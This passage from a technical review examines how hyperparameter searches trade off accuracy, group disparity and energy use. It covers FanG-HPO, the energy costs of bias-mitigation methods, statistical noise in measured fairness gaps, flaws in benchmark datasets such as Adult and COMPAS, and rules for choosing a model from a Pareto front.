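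The program keeps a half-data result for a setting x only if

|μ_full(x) − μ_half(x)| ≤ m × σ_full(x)

Here μ_full and μ_half are the two Gaussian processes' predictions for that measure, σ_full is the standard deviation of the full-data prediction, and m is a constant with a recommended value of 1. For example, if the full-data process predicts a parity gap of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the program keeps the half-data result when the half-data process predicts 0.14 and ignores it when that process predicts 0.17. The test is lenient early in the search, when σ_full is large, and becomes stricter as full-data results accumulate. The program applies the test to each measure separately, so it may use a half-data trial's error rate but not its gap.

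The program then fits a combined Gaussian process for each measure, using all the full-data results and the half-data results that passed. It chooses the next trial in two steps:

1. It picks the setting with the largest expected gain in hypervolume.
2. It picks the data size with the lowest value of cost × discrepancy, where the discrepancy is the difference from the full-data predictions, added up over both measures.

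The software probably compares each data size with the combined prediction, although step 2 describes a comparison with the full dataset. Following step 2 literally would always select the full dataset, because its discrepancy from itself is zero, but the program used half the data in 7% to 52% of evaluations. Suppose the combined processes predict an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.100, the full-data processes predict 0.160 and 0.110, and the half-data processes predict 0.155 and 0.125. The full data would score 1 × 0.020 = 0.020 and the half data 0.5 × 0.030 = 0.015, so the program would use half the data. A safeguard overrides this choice with a full-data evaluation whenever the combined process contains more half-data results than full-data results.

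### What FanG-HPO found

Candelieri and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset of 1,000 people and a law-school dataset. They tuned neural networks, random forests, XGBoost and support vector machines, and ran ten searches for each type of model on each dataset.

They compared it with two other methods that save computing time. Schmucker and colleagues' method uses successive halving, which here means dropping a setting if its first cross-validation folds look poor. BoTorch-MOMF also evaluates some settings on half the data, but treats the amount of data as one more hyperparameter. Schmucker and colleagues' method ran first, with 200 settings, and the other two were given the budget it had used.

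XGBoost gave the best fronts on all four datasets, with the largest hypervolume and the most models to choose from. Random forests gave poor fronts, with accurate models but few small gaps. The narrow search may explain this better than any limit of forests themselves, because the researchers varied only two forest settings, the number of trees and the number of columns each split could consider. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found a wide range of gaps among forests when they also varied other settings, such as the minimum leaf size. For XGBoost, the researchers varied seven settings, including penalties strong enough to produce constant predictors. Hypervolume is again measured from an error of 1 and a gap of 1, so a constant predictor would add a lot to it.

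On every dataset, at least one family's front dominated the models from two algorithms that limit disparity during training. Candelieri and colleagues built these fronts by pooling the best results of all 30 searches, but ran each of the two algorithms only five times, at a single disparity limit of 0.1. The comparison therefore favors the searches, because picking the best of many results tends to overstate performance.

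Successive halving took more running time than FanG-HPO for every family, and more than BoTorch-MOMF for every family except random forests. The reason may be how few settings it evaluated fully:

| Method | Settings evaluated on all the data | Settings on the front, XGBoost on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Schmucker and colleagues' method | 4% to 6% | 1% |
| BoTorch-MOMF | 8% to 46% | 8% |
| FanG-HPO | 48% to 93% | 19% |

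Only fully evaluated settings could join a front. Schmucker and colleagues' method abandoned about 95% of its settings, so the folds it had already run on them did not count toward its front.

The study measured running time, not energy. Tornede and colleagues consider running time a poor measure of a method's efficiency because it depends on the hardware, but they consider it a practical stand-in for environmental impact. All three methods ran on the same type of virtual machine, so running time is a reasonable stand-in within a single family, but a weaker one across families.

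The running times also exclude the methods' own calculations, which Candelieri and colleagues call negligible. Those calculations may not be negligible for 1,000 rows, where training takes a fraction of a second. The study didn't include a plain random search on the full data, so it doesn't show how much energy a developer would save by using FanG-HPO instead.

Other researchers also measure time instead of energy. *Automated Computational Energy Minimization of ML Algorithms using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports a large energy saving with no loss of predictive quality, but the saving is in running time. *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) describes a search that measures energy with CodeCarbon. It treats the readings as exact, although Fischer compared CodeCarbon with a wall meter and found its readings too low.

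### Changing the training instead

A developer can also train one model with a bias-mitigation method. De Martino and colleagues measured the energy this takes in their 3,360 training runs. These are their results for the Adult dataset, with groups defined by both sex and race, averaged over logistic regression, linear support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost.

| Method | How it works | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy | Energy | Training time |
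|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.86 | 277 J | 2.0 s |
| Reweighing | Changes the weights of training rows | 0.16 | 0.85 | 271 J | 2.0 s |
| Gerry Fair Classifier | Limits disparity across many subgroups | 0.18 | 0.84 | 88 J | 0.44 s |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Builds a disparity measure into training | 0.006 | 0.39 | 93 J | 0.45 s |
| Prejudice Remover | Adds a penalty on disparity | 0.096 | 0.80 | 151 J | 0.50 s |
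| Grid search reduction | Refits with different costs for errors and keeps the best model | 0.17 | 0.80 | 1,001 J | 7.9 s |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Refits repeatedly and keeps a mixture of models | 0.014 | 0.80 | 5,332 J | 43 s |

Exponentiated gradient reduction nearly closed the gap and used 19 times as much energy as ordinary training. In each round, the program trains an ordinary model and checks which group receives too few positive predictions. It then multiplies the penalty for that shortfall by an exponential factor, so that some errors count more in the next round. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

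Most of the energy therefore goes to refitting. Training time rose by a factor of about 21 and the size of the stored model by a factor of 14, which is consistent with a method that trains many models and keeps them. De Martino and colleagues measured only training energy, but predictions would also use more energy if the software consults every stored model for each person. Candelieri and colleagues list as another drawback that randomized classifiers may give the same person different answers at different times.

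The accuracy of 0.80 looks better than it is. A constant predictor would reach about 0.76 on Adult, so the method gave up six of the ten points by which ordinary training beats it. The other datasets show how much this varies:

| Dataset | Parity gap, untreated | Parity gap, exponentiated gradient | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, exponentiated gradient | Accuracy of a constant predictor | Energy, untreated | Energy, exponentiated gradient |
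|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.22 | 0.014 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 277 J | 5,332 J |
| Medical expenses | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 95 J | 4,353 J |
| German credit | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 30 J | 1,469 J |
| COMPAS | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 34 J | 527 J |

The best result was on COMPAS, where the gap almost disappeared and the model's lead over the constant predictor fell only from twelve points to ten. On the medical data, the lead fell from three points to about one.

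The small energy figures are doubtful. Ordinary training on the German credit data took 0.075 seconds and 30 joules, which implies 400 watts, far more than the study's laptop processor can draw. The software probably adds a roughly fixed amount of energy to every measurement. Exponentiated gradient reduction took 200 times as long as ordinary training on this dataset, so the measured ratio of 49 between their energy use is probably too low.

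### Cheap ways to narrow a gap

Reweighing calculates a weight for each combination of group and outcome before training:

weight = share of the group × share of the outcome ÷ share of people with both

In the invented example of 100 women and 100 men, each sex is half of the people, and 40% of all people have high incomes. High-earning women are 15% of the total, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33. High-earning men are 25%, so theirs is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. The developer then trains the model once, which explains why the method used no more energy than ordinary training on Adult.

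Reweighing narrowed the parity gap on Adult only from 0.22 to 0.16, but it narrowed the gaps that use true outcomes much more. De Martino and colleagues summed three measures for each method: the parity gap, the gap in true-positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The sum on Adult was 0.52 for ordinary training, 0.19 for reweighing and 0.15 for exponentiated gradient reduction. A developer who cares about equalized odds could therefore get most of the benefit on Adult by reweighing, with about a twentieth of the energy that exponentiated gradient reduction uses. On COMPAS, the sums for the same three methods were 0.77, 0.33 and 0.09, so exponentiated gradient reduction had a clear advantage there.

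In these sums, the researchers averaged signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions in two model families can cancel out and make a method look better than it is.

Four mitigation methods used less energy on the Adult dataset than ordinary training, but Reweighing saved only 6 joules, and the difference was statistically significant only for the Gerry Fair and Meta Fair classifiers. De Martino and colleagues suggest that some methods may simplify the model or reduce overfitting. A plainer explanation is that the software for these two classifiers and for Prejudice Remover probably trains its own simple model instead of a random forest or XGBoost. The average for ordinary training includes those slower models, so the saving would come from changing the model, not from mitigation.

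On Adult, the Meta Fair Classifier appears to have the best combination of gap (0.006) and energy use (93 joules), but its accuracy was 0.39, about half that of a constant predictor that answers "low income" for everyone. A model that labeled about 85% of people "high income", including all the real high earners, would have this accuracy, so the small gap is that of a near-constant predictor. Reversing its predictions would raise the accuracy to 0.61, still below the constant predictor's. On COMPAS, it had a respectable accuracy of 0.68 but a gap of 0.32, wider than the 0.27 of ordinary training.

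Among the other methods, higher energy use did not reliably go with a smaller gap either. Grid search reduction used 641 joules on the medical data, nearly seven times as much as ordinary training, and widened the parity gap from 0.09 to 0.25.

De Martino and colleagues left out post-processing because it doesn't affect training. It may well use the least energy, since it only changes the decision thresholds of an existing model. In *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) tested another low-energy approach, ordinary data preparation such as filling in missing values or duplicating rows from the rarer outcome. They trained one random forest for each of eight techniques on five datasets. Gaps narrowed significantly on the German credit data but not on Adult. They measured lost predictive performance but not energy use, though most of these techniques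 need only one training run.

### Mitigation inside a search

One run of exponentiated gradient reduction on Adult uses as much energy as 19 ordinary trials, so it uses less energy than a search of 100 trials. If a developer also tuned hyperparameters and used the method in every trial, a search of 2,000 trials would emit about 1 kilogram, compared with 52 grams for ordinary training.

Searches that add a penalty on disparity also require training many models. Islam and colleagues narrowed the gaps between groups without losing accuracy, but they trained ten times as many penalized networks as ordinary ones.

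### Language models

For large models, the stage at which a developer intervenes has a much larger effect on energy use. Hessenthaler and colleagues (2022) reviewed nine methods for reducing stereotypes in language models and estimated, but did not measure, how much energy each would add.

Methods that correct a trained model's internal representations by direct calculation need little energy. Retraining a model from scratch on altered text needs the most, and the developer has to repeat it for every stereotype. Fine-tuning used about a tenth as much energy as training from scratch in the BERT measurement, but the developer has to repeat it for every task. Adapters, which are small modules added to a finished model, take less energy to train, but they add about 1% more parameters, which slightly raises the energy used for every prediction.

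Hessenthaler and colleagues also tested saving energy first and checking for disparity afterwards. They distilled BERT into smaller models and measured stereotypes about gender, race, age and illness, such as whether a model associated certain occupations with men. Distillation sometimes made the stereotypes stronger, contrary to an earlier finding that compression could reduce them. Developers who distill a pretrained tabular model into a small network or a set of trees to save energy should measure the gap between groups again on the smaller model.

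## Do the trade-offs hold on new data?

Large trade-offs usually hold for new people from the same population, but small differences between models often don't. A search scores every trial on a limited number of people, so models reach its Pareto front partly by chance. Chance affects measured group disparity more than measured accuracy, because the gap depends on results from the smaller group, which has fewer people to measure. Training energy doesn't depend on who is in the test set.

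### Selection optimism

A model's measured accuracy depends on which people happen to be in the test set. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy a measured on n people, it is

√(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

An accuracy of 0.67 measured on a quarter of the 7,214 people in COMPAS (about 1,800) has a standard error of 0.011, so a model whose true accuracy is 0.67 will typically score between 0.66 and 0.68.

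A search keeps the highest of many such scores. If 2,000 models all have a true accuracy of 0.67 and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 3.4 standard errors too high on average, or 0.71 instead of 0.67. The number of trials has a fairly weak effect on this error, which averages 2.5 standard errors with 100 trials and 3.9 with 10,000.

Real trials are not independent, because the same people are hard for most models to classify. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of ρ, then

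selection optimism = 3.4 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

With ρ = 0.9, the optimism falls to 1.1 standard errors, or about 0.012 on COMPAS. It is even smaller if a few models are truly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one is selected.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the effect in 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They fitted a regression to the difference between the winner's validation score and its score on 5,000 new people. For XGBoost tuned for accuracy, it gives these estimates:

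| Rows available | How the search scored each trial | Optimism in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | One validation set of 100 rows | 0.042 |
| 500 | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.021 |
| 500 | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | One validation set of 1,000 rows | 0.016 |

At an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error on 100 rows is 0.04. The first estimate is therefore about one standard error, while 500 independent scores would give three standard errors. This suggests that real trials are highly correlated.

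An inflated score does no harm if the search still picks a good model, so Schneider and colleagues also measured overtuning. This occurs when the model finally chosen does worse on new data than one that ranked first earlier in the same search. They express the loss as a share of the largest improvement over the first model tried. If the first model has a test error of 0.20, a later leader reaches 0.15 and the final choice has 0.16, the search has lost 0.01 of a 0.05 gain, or 20%. Above 100%, the final model is worse than the first.

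One analysis of published search records from seven studies left out the 38.5% of searches that had improved the test score by less than 0.001. About 60% of the rest had no overtuning, and about 10% lost more on the test score than they had gained. Flexible models were more vulnerable, with odds of overtuning about four times as high for XGBoost as for a penalized linear model. These results cover only predictive scores, and no comparable study seems to exist for group disparities.

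### Noise in the gap between groups

The demographic parity gap has a larger standard error than accuracy because it compares two groups, one of which may be small. For positive-prediction rates r₀ and r₁ in groups of n₀ and n₁ people, it is

√(r₀ × (1 − r₀) ÷ n₀ + r₁ × (1 − r₁) ÷ n₁)

About a fifth of the people in COMPAS are women, so a test set of 1,800 has roughly 350 women and 1,450 men. If both rates are near 0.4, the standard error is 0.029. The same calculation for typical models on three datasets gives:

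| Test set | People | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of the parity gap, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 20% of rows | 200 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, 25% of rows | 1,800 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Adult, 20% of rows | 9,768 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

A measured gap of 0.10 on COMPAS is consistent with a true gap anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. The equalized odds gap is even noisier, because the true-positive rate is computed only from people who reoffended. If 125 women and 690 men reoffended, the standard error of the difference in their true-positive rates is about 0.05.

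A search for low disparity selects models whose measured disparity is low by chance. Suppose all 2,000 models have a true gap of 0.05 on COMPAS. We would expect about 130 to have a measured gap of 0.01 or less, and the developer would find them at the low-disparity end of the front.

Noise also inflates the measured gaps of ordinary models, because an absolute difference can't be negative. A non-constant model with a true gap of zero would have an average measured gap of 0.02 on COMPAS. The error grows with the number of groups. With four groups of 100 people and the same true rate of 0.4 in each, the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates would average 0.10. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common summaries of disparity across groups have this upward error, which is largest when some groups are small.

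In small samples, the direction of a gap can change. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) compared predictions of occupation for women and men. With 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, the true-positive rate for surgeons was usually lower for one gender, but in some samples it was lower for the other. With 10,000, the models predicted "surgeon" for only 41 people in the test set. The gap in positive predictions was more stable, and the paper recommends using that gap for small datasets.

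*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested whether a model chosen for its low disparity keeps that advantage on new data. For each type of model, it trained 10,000 versions on random resamples of the training data. It then repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest parity gap on evaluation data and measured that model on separate test data.

| Dataset | Model | Change in parity gap on test data, compared with the average model | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on test data |
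|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | −0.045 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.017 | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | −0.010 | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | −0.002 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | −0.014 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest | −0.006 | 1.3% |

On Adult, the advantage carried over to new people. On German Credit, none of the 100 models reduced the gap between groups by a statistically significant amount. There was almost no improvement to find there, because the starting gap was small and the dataset has only 1,000 rows.

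### Luck in training

Even with a fixed test set, training the same model twice can produce different gaps between groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times on US census data to predict income, with the same settings and data split. The equalized odds gap between women and men varied widely, while the F1 score hardly changed.

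The main cause of the variation was the order of the rows during training. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed this order and varied only the network's random starting weights, most of the variation disappeared. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable, and the rows seen most recently had the strongest influence. Choosing the order for a single pass through the data could widen or narrow the gap between groups with little effect on overall performance.

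A hyperparameter setting can therefore produce a range of gaps, and one trial shows only one of them. If a developer picks the setting with the smallest gap and retrains with it on more data, as is common, the new model may have a wider gap. Keeping the original trained model avoids this. Ganesh and colleagues also suggest a check that needs only one training run, which is to record how much the gap changes between passes through the data late in training. They found that this range was a good proxy for the variation across separate runs.

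Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at how much individual predictions vary. They trained 101 models on resamples of the same data and calculated, for each person, the chance that two of the models agree:

agreement = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict "negative" and B₁ predict "positive". If 80 models give one answer and 21 the other, the agreement is 0.67. If the models split evenly, the agreement is about 0.5 and the prediction for that person is effectively arbitrary. With random forests, predictions were effectively arbitrary for almost a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test set.

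Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction for a person when the models' agreement was below 0.75. On COMPAS, the gap in false-positive rates between white and nonwhite defendants was then 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than many studies report for single models. They conclude that most benchmark datasets are close to fair once researchers account for this variation, though Adult is one of the exceptions.

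That conclusion is too broad for a developer who has to make a decision about every person. With random forests on COMPAS, the simplest version of the method would leave almost half of the people without a prediction, and their outcomes would depend on some other process. The finding also concerns error rates, so it doesn't cover the demographic parity gaps that come from unequal base rates.

### How a front changes on test data

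Noise can knock models off the front. Take models A, B and C from the six-model example and look only at accuracy and the parity gap. Suppose a fresh test set gives these scores:

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation gap | Test accuracy | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.835 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

On the test data, A is worse than B on both measures, so a developer who chose A for its accuracy would have rejected the better model.

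Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a way to measure how well a validation front holds on test data. They take the models on the front and calculate two hypervolumes from their test scores. The optimistic hypervolume leaves out models that another model on the front dominates on the test data, here A. The pessimistic one leaves out models that dominate another on the test data, here B, so it describes the worst choices a developer could make from the front. With the worst point at an error of 0.24 and a gap of 0.20, the hypervolume is 0.0117 on the validation data, and the optimistic and pessimistic test values are 0.0096 and 0.0084. The difference between the two test values, 0.0012, is the approximation gap.

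They tuned random forests on German Credit with random search, using 200 rows for validation and 200 for testing. Their two measures were precision and the true-positive rate:

| Trials | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic, test data | Pessimistic, test data | Approximation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

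As the search grew from 200 to 500 trials, the front appeared to improve, but its worst models became worse on new data. This result comes from one small dataset and one random split, so the effect may be unusually large or small. Fronts that include a parity gap should also change on new data, since that gap is at least as noisy with so few rows.

Choosing the Pareto front on test data hides whether its trade-offs hold on new data. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) calculates each front from the test scores of every model in the run. Feurer and colleagues warn against this because the developer can't know in advance which models will do well on the test data. A method could also gain hypervolume just by producing more models.

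*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a front measured on enough data includes good approximations of all the truly optimal models. Even then, the front can include models that come close to a truly optimal one on some measures but not on others, so not every model on it is a good choice.

### Problems with the benchmark datasets

A front that holds up on test data can still mislead if the dataset is a poor guide to real decisions. Adult comes from a 1994 US survey and appears in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced its source and recovered the actual incomes, so they could change the $50,000 threshold. The median income at the time was about $26,000, and so few women earned more than $50,000 that a standard logistic regression classified 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of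 people overall.

The income threshold affects the measured trade-off. Ding and colleagues applied three bias-mitigation methods at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. Closing the parity gap lowered accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Studies that use only the standard version of Adult may therefore show a smaller loss of accuracy from reducing the gap than they would on a task where about half of the people are positive.

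The news organization ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data to follow defendants for two years, but it mistakenly kept people with less than two years of records if they had reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 such people. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The accuracy and error rates of the COMPAS risk score hardly change, but always predicting that a defendant won't reoffend would now be right 63.8% of the time instead of 54.9%. If a trained model's accuracy stayed at 67%, its lead over that constant prediction would shrink from 12 percentage points to 3, though a model retrained on the corrected data might do better.

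The outcome in COMPAS is also a new arrest, which depends on policing as well as on crime. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes criticisms by Bao and colleagues, including the lack of reliable true outcomes and errors in recorded race. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that when measurement errors differ between groups, a model's true accuracy and disparity can both differ from the measured values. A larger test set would not correct these differences.

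Wider collections of tabular data have problems too. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage in some of the datasets. The researchers also reran a well-known benchmark of 36 datasets with 100 trials per model and five-fold cross-validation, and a plain neural network outperformed all 18 models in the original results. Rankings of model families can therefore reflect how thoroughly researchers searched for hyperparameters.

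### Other places and later years

Most studies draw their test data from the same source as their training data. Ding and colleagues built larger datasets from recent census surveys, with 1.66 million people for the income task, then trained gradient-boosted trees on one state's data and tested them on other states. Accuracy and the parity gap between racial groups changed unpredictably from state to state. Separate decision thresholds for each group that closed the gap in the first state often left one elsewhere. Closing the gap within a single state lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by almost five in others.

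Parity gaps were much more stable over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on data up to 2018, but their gaps stayed almost constant, with or without bias mitigation. A lender that keeps serving the same region may therefore be able to rely on its front for a few years. Five years of ordinary change are weak evidence of what would happen after a recession or a change in who applies.

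Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested whether whole fronts held on images from other hospitals. Models with better overall performance in Boston also tended to do better elsewhere, but gaps between groups often did not carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Models on the Boston front were often not on the front at another hospital.

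A model trained on images from Stanford wrongly declared women and men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal representations revealed least about patients' age, race and sex often had the smallest gaps at new hospitals. Whether this holds for tabular data is unknown, and measuring the gap at a new site requires labeled data from that site.

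### Remedies and their cost

A developer can reduce most of this noise, at a cost in data or energy. The table uses the average of 26 milligrams per training run on Adult from De Martino and colleagues' study:

| Remedy for a search of 2,000 trials | Training runs | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One validation set | 2,000 | 52 g |
| Five-fold cross-validation for every trial | 10,000 | 260 g |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times for every trial | 50,000 | 1,300 g |
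| One validation set, then repeated cross-validation for the 50 best candidates | 3,250 | 85 g |

Five-fold cross-validation scores every available row instead of a fifth of them, which reduces the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Tschalzev and colleagues found that cross-validation almost always gave better final models than a single validation set, though part of that gain came from averaging the five models' predictions rather than from better selection. Repeating cross-validation averages out lucky splits and training runs, but it doesn't add people to a small group.

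A separate test set needs no extra training but leaves fewer rows for everything else. It works only if the developer uses it once, after choosing a model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes people who deliberately report the most favorable of many comparisons, and notes that standard corrections for multiple comparisons apply. For example, with 20 comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, each comparison would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that setting aside another set to choose the final model can make that model worse, because it leaves less data for the search.

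Confidence intervals take very little computation. The developer can resample the validation rows a thousand times, recalculate every model's scores each time and count how often each model is on the Pareto front. A model that appears there in 95% of the resamples is a much safer candidate than one that appears in 30%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that resampling is unreliable for very small groups, so developers need other methods for those groups.

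To be 95% confident that a model's true parity gap is below 0.05, a developer needs a measured gap at least 1.64 standard errors below that limit. On the Adult test set, a measured gap of 0.038 would be low enough. On COMPAS it would have to be 0.002 or less, and on German Credit even a measured gap of zero would not be low enough.

Differences between two models are easier to measure, because both make predictions for the same people and only the people they disagree about affect the difference. If two models disagree about 10% of the 1,800 people in the COMPAS test set, the standard error is about 0.007 for the difference in accuracy and 0.019 for the difference in parity gap. In that case, the test set can't reliably distinguish parity gaps of 0.03 and 0.05, or accuracies of 0.67 and 0.68.

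*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) accounts for such ties when selecting a model. It keeps the models on the validation front whose error is within a set tolerance and picks the one with the most similar predicted scores for women and men. It then retrains that model on the full training set and tests it once on held-out data. Setting the tolerance at about one standard error of the difference in error would keep the search from rejecting a model because of a few people in the validation set.

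## How should one model be chosen from the front?

A developer who has a Pareto front still needs a rule, or at least a reason, for choosing one model from it. Common rules select different models even in the six-model example, and several select the constant predictor.

### Adding up scaled scores

The simplest rule gives accuracy, group disparity and energy use equal weight. Because they have different units, the developer rescales each from 0 for the best value in the search to 1 for the worst, adds the results and takes the model with the lowest total. Pagliari and colleagues chose their compromise models in much the same way.

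Suppose the search had also trained a model H with an accuracy of 0.86, a demographic parity gap of 0.18 and a training energy of 4,000 joules. Model A dominates H because it is equally accurate, has a smaller gap and uses a tenth of the energy. The table shows the totals with and without H. Each sum lists the shortfall in accuracy, the gap and the energy, in that order.

| Model | Six models | Six models and H |
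|---|---|---|
| A (0.86, 0.17, 400 J) | 0 + 0.17/0.17 + 395/395 = 2.00 | 0 + 0.17/0.18 + 395/3,995 = 1.04 |
| B (0.85, 0.12, 90 J) | 0.01/0.10 + 0.12/0.17 + 85/395 = 1.02 | 0.01/0.10 + 0.12/0.18 + 85/3,995 = 0.79 |
| C (0.83, 0.06, 150 J) | 0.03/0.10 + 0.06/0.17 + 145/395 = 1.02 | 0.03/0.10 + 0.06/0.18 + 145/3,995 = 0.67 |
| D (0.82, 0.10, 200 J) | 0.04/0.10 + 0.10/0.17 + 195/395 = 1.48 | 0.04/0.10 + 0.10/0.18 + 195/3,995 = 1.00 |
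| E (0.80, 0.14, 10 J) | 0.06/0.10 + 0.14/0.17 + 5/395 = 1.44 | 0.06/0.10 + 0.14/0.18 + 5/3,995 = 1.38 |
| F (0.76, 0.00, 5 J) | 0.10/0.10 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 | 0.10/0.10 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |
| H (0.86, 0.18, 4,000 J) | – | 0 + 0.18/0.18 + 3,995/3,995 = 2.00 |

Without H, the rule picks F, the constant predictor. Adding H makes it pick C by a clear margin and moves F to third place, even though nobody would use H and the other six models are unchanged. The choice therefore depends on an irrelevant candidate.

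H changes the result because it widens the range of energy use. Equal weighting treats the full range of each measure as equally important, so the models in the search, not the developer, determine how many joules offset one point of accuracy. Among the original six models, ten points of accuracy count as much as 395 joules, so one point offsets about 40 joules, or 4 milligrams of CO2-equivalent at the average carbon intensity of American electricity. With H in the search, one point offsets 400 joules.

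Removing candidates can also change which model the rule picks. If the developer discards F, the rule picks C (0.86, against 0.92 for B). If the developer also discards E, the rule picks B (0.80, against 0.94 for C).

Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the original ones. In *PEJWAK*, Edalatpanah (2026) ranked eight hypothetical suppliers on five criteria. When he added a ninth that was worse than all the others on every criterion, three pairs of the original suppliers swapped places. His scoring formula is more elaborate than a plain sum, but he attributes the reversals to the scaling step.

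The top supplier kept its place in that example, and winners may be fairly stable in general. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) took 27 rankings reproduced from published decision methods and made the losing options slightly worse. The winner stayed first in 96.3% of cases. Hyperparameter search is a harder case because one neural network that uses a lot of energy can stretch the energy range a hundredfold, whereas Cabral and colleagues limited how much they worsened each option.

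Researchers disagree about whether a rank reversal is an error. Saaty and Vargas argued that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. For example, a diner who sees an unexpectedly good dish on the menu may reasonably revise their opinion of the kitchen. This argument is weak here, because a lender who finds a network that wastes energy in a random search learns nothing from it about how much a wrongly refused loan matters.

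### Fixed reference values

Edalatpanah proves that the reversals disappear if the developer fixes the ends of each scale without looking at the candidates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scaling of this kind for combining results from many benchmarks. Each benchmark's lower and upper reference scores map to 0 and 1, and a model can score outside that range. The developers raised the upper references as stronger models arrived, so totals are comparable only if they use the same references.

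For the six models, a developer might decide in advance that ten points of accuracy, 20 points of gap and 1,000 joules matter equally. C then has the lowest total, 0.75, against 0.79 for B and about 1.0 for F, and these totals are the same with or without H. If the developer had chosen 500 joules instead of 1,000, B would win with 0.88 against 0.90 for C. The two models tie at 600 joules, and B wins at any lower figure.

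Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, object that methods with fixed references give stable results, but ones that may depend heavily on the values people choose, and choosing them well takes expertise that is not always available. Still, a developer can defend or change a written exchange rate between objectives, while a rate set by the most wasteful model in the search depends on which models the search happened to include.

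### Thresholds

A developer can set limits on two of the measures and minimize the third instead of adding all three together. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* describes the general form, which keeps one risk below a limit and then minimizes another.

Suppose accuracy must be at least 0.82 and the gap at most 0.10, and the developer chooses the qualifying model that uses the least energy. A, B and E exceed the gap limit, and F falls below the accuracy minimum. C and D qualify, and C uses less energy (150 joules against 200), so the developer chooses C. H also exceeds the gap limit, so including it doesn't change the choice.

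Changing a limit can still change the result abruptly. With a gap limit of 0.12, B qualifies and is chosen, at 90 joules. With a limit of 0.05, no model qualifies. A developer who sets limits before the search may therefore set ones that no model meets, which is one reason Robertson and colleagues prefer to explore the whole front and apply limits afterwards. But a developer who has already seen the front can adjust the limits to select a model they already favor.

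Some researchers set the accuracy floor relative to the best model. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, allowed an accuracy loss of up to five percentage points compared with a network trained without regard to disparity, then chose the setting with the best score on a given fairness measure. Of the six models, A, B, C and D fall within this limit, and C would be chosen because it has the smallest gap of the four. With a tolerance of ten points, the choice would be F.

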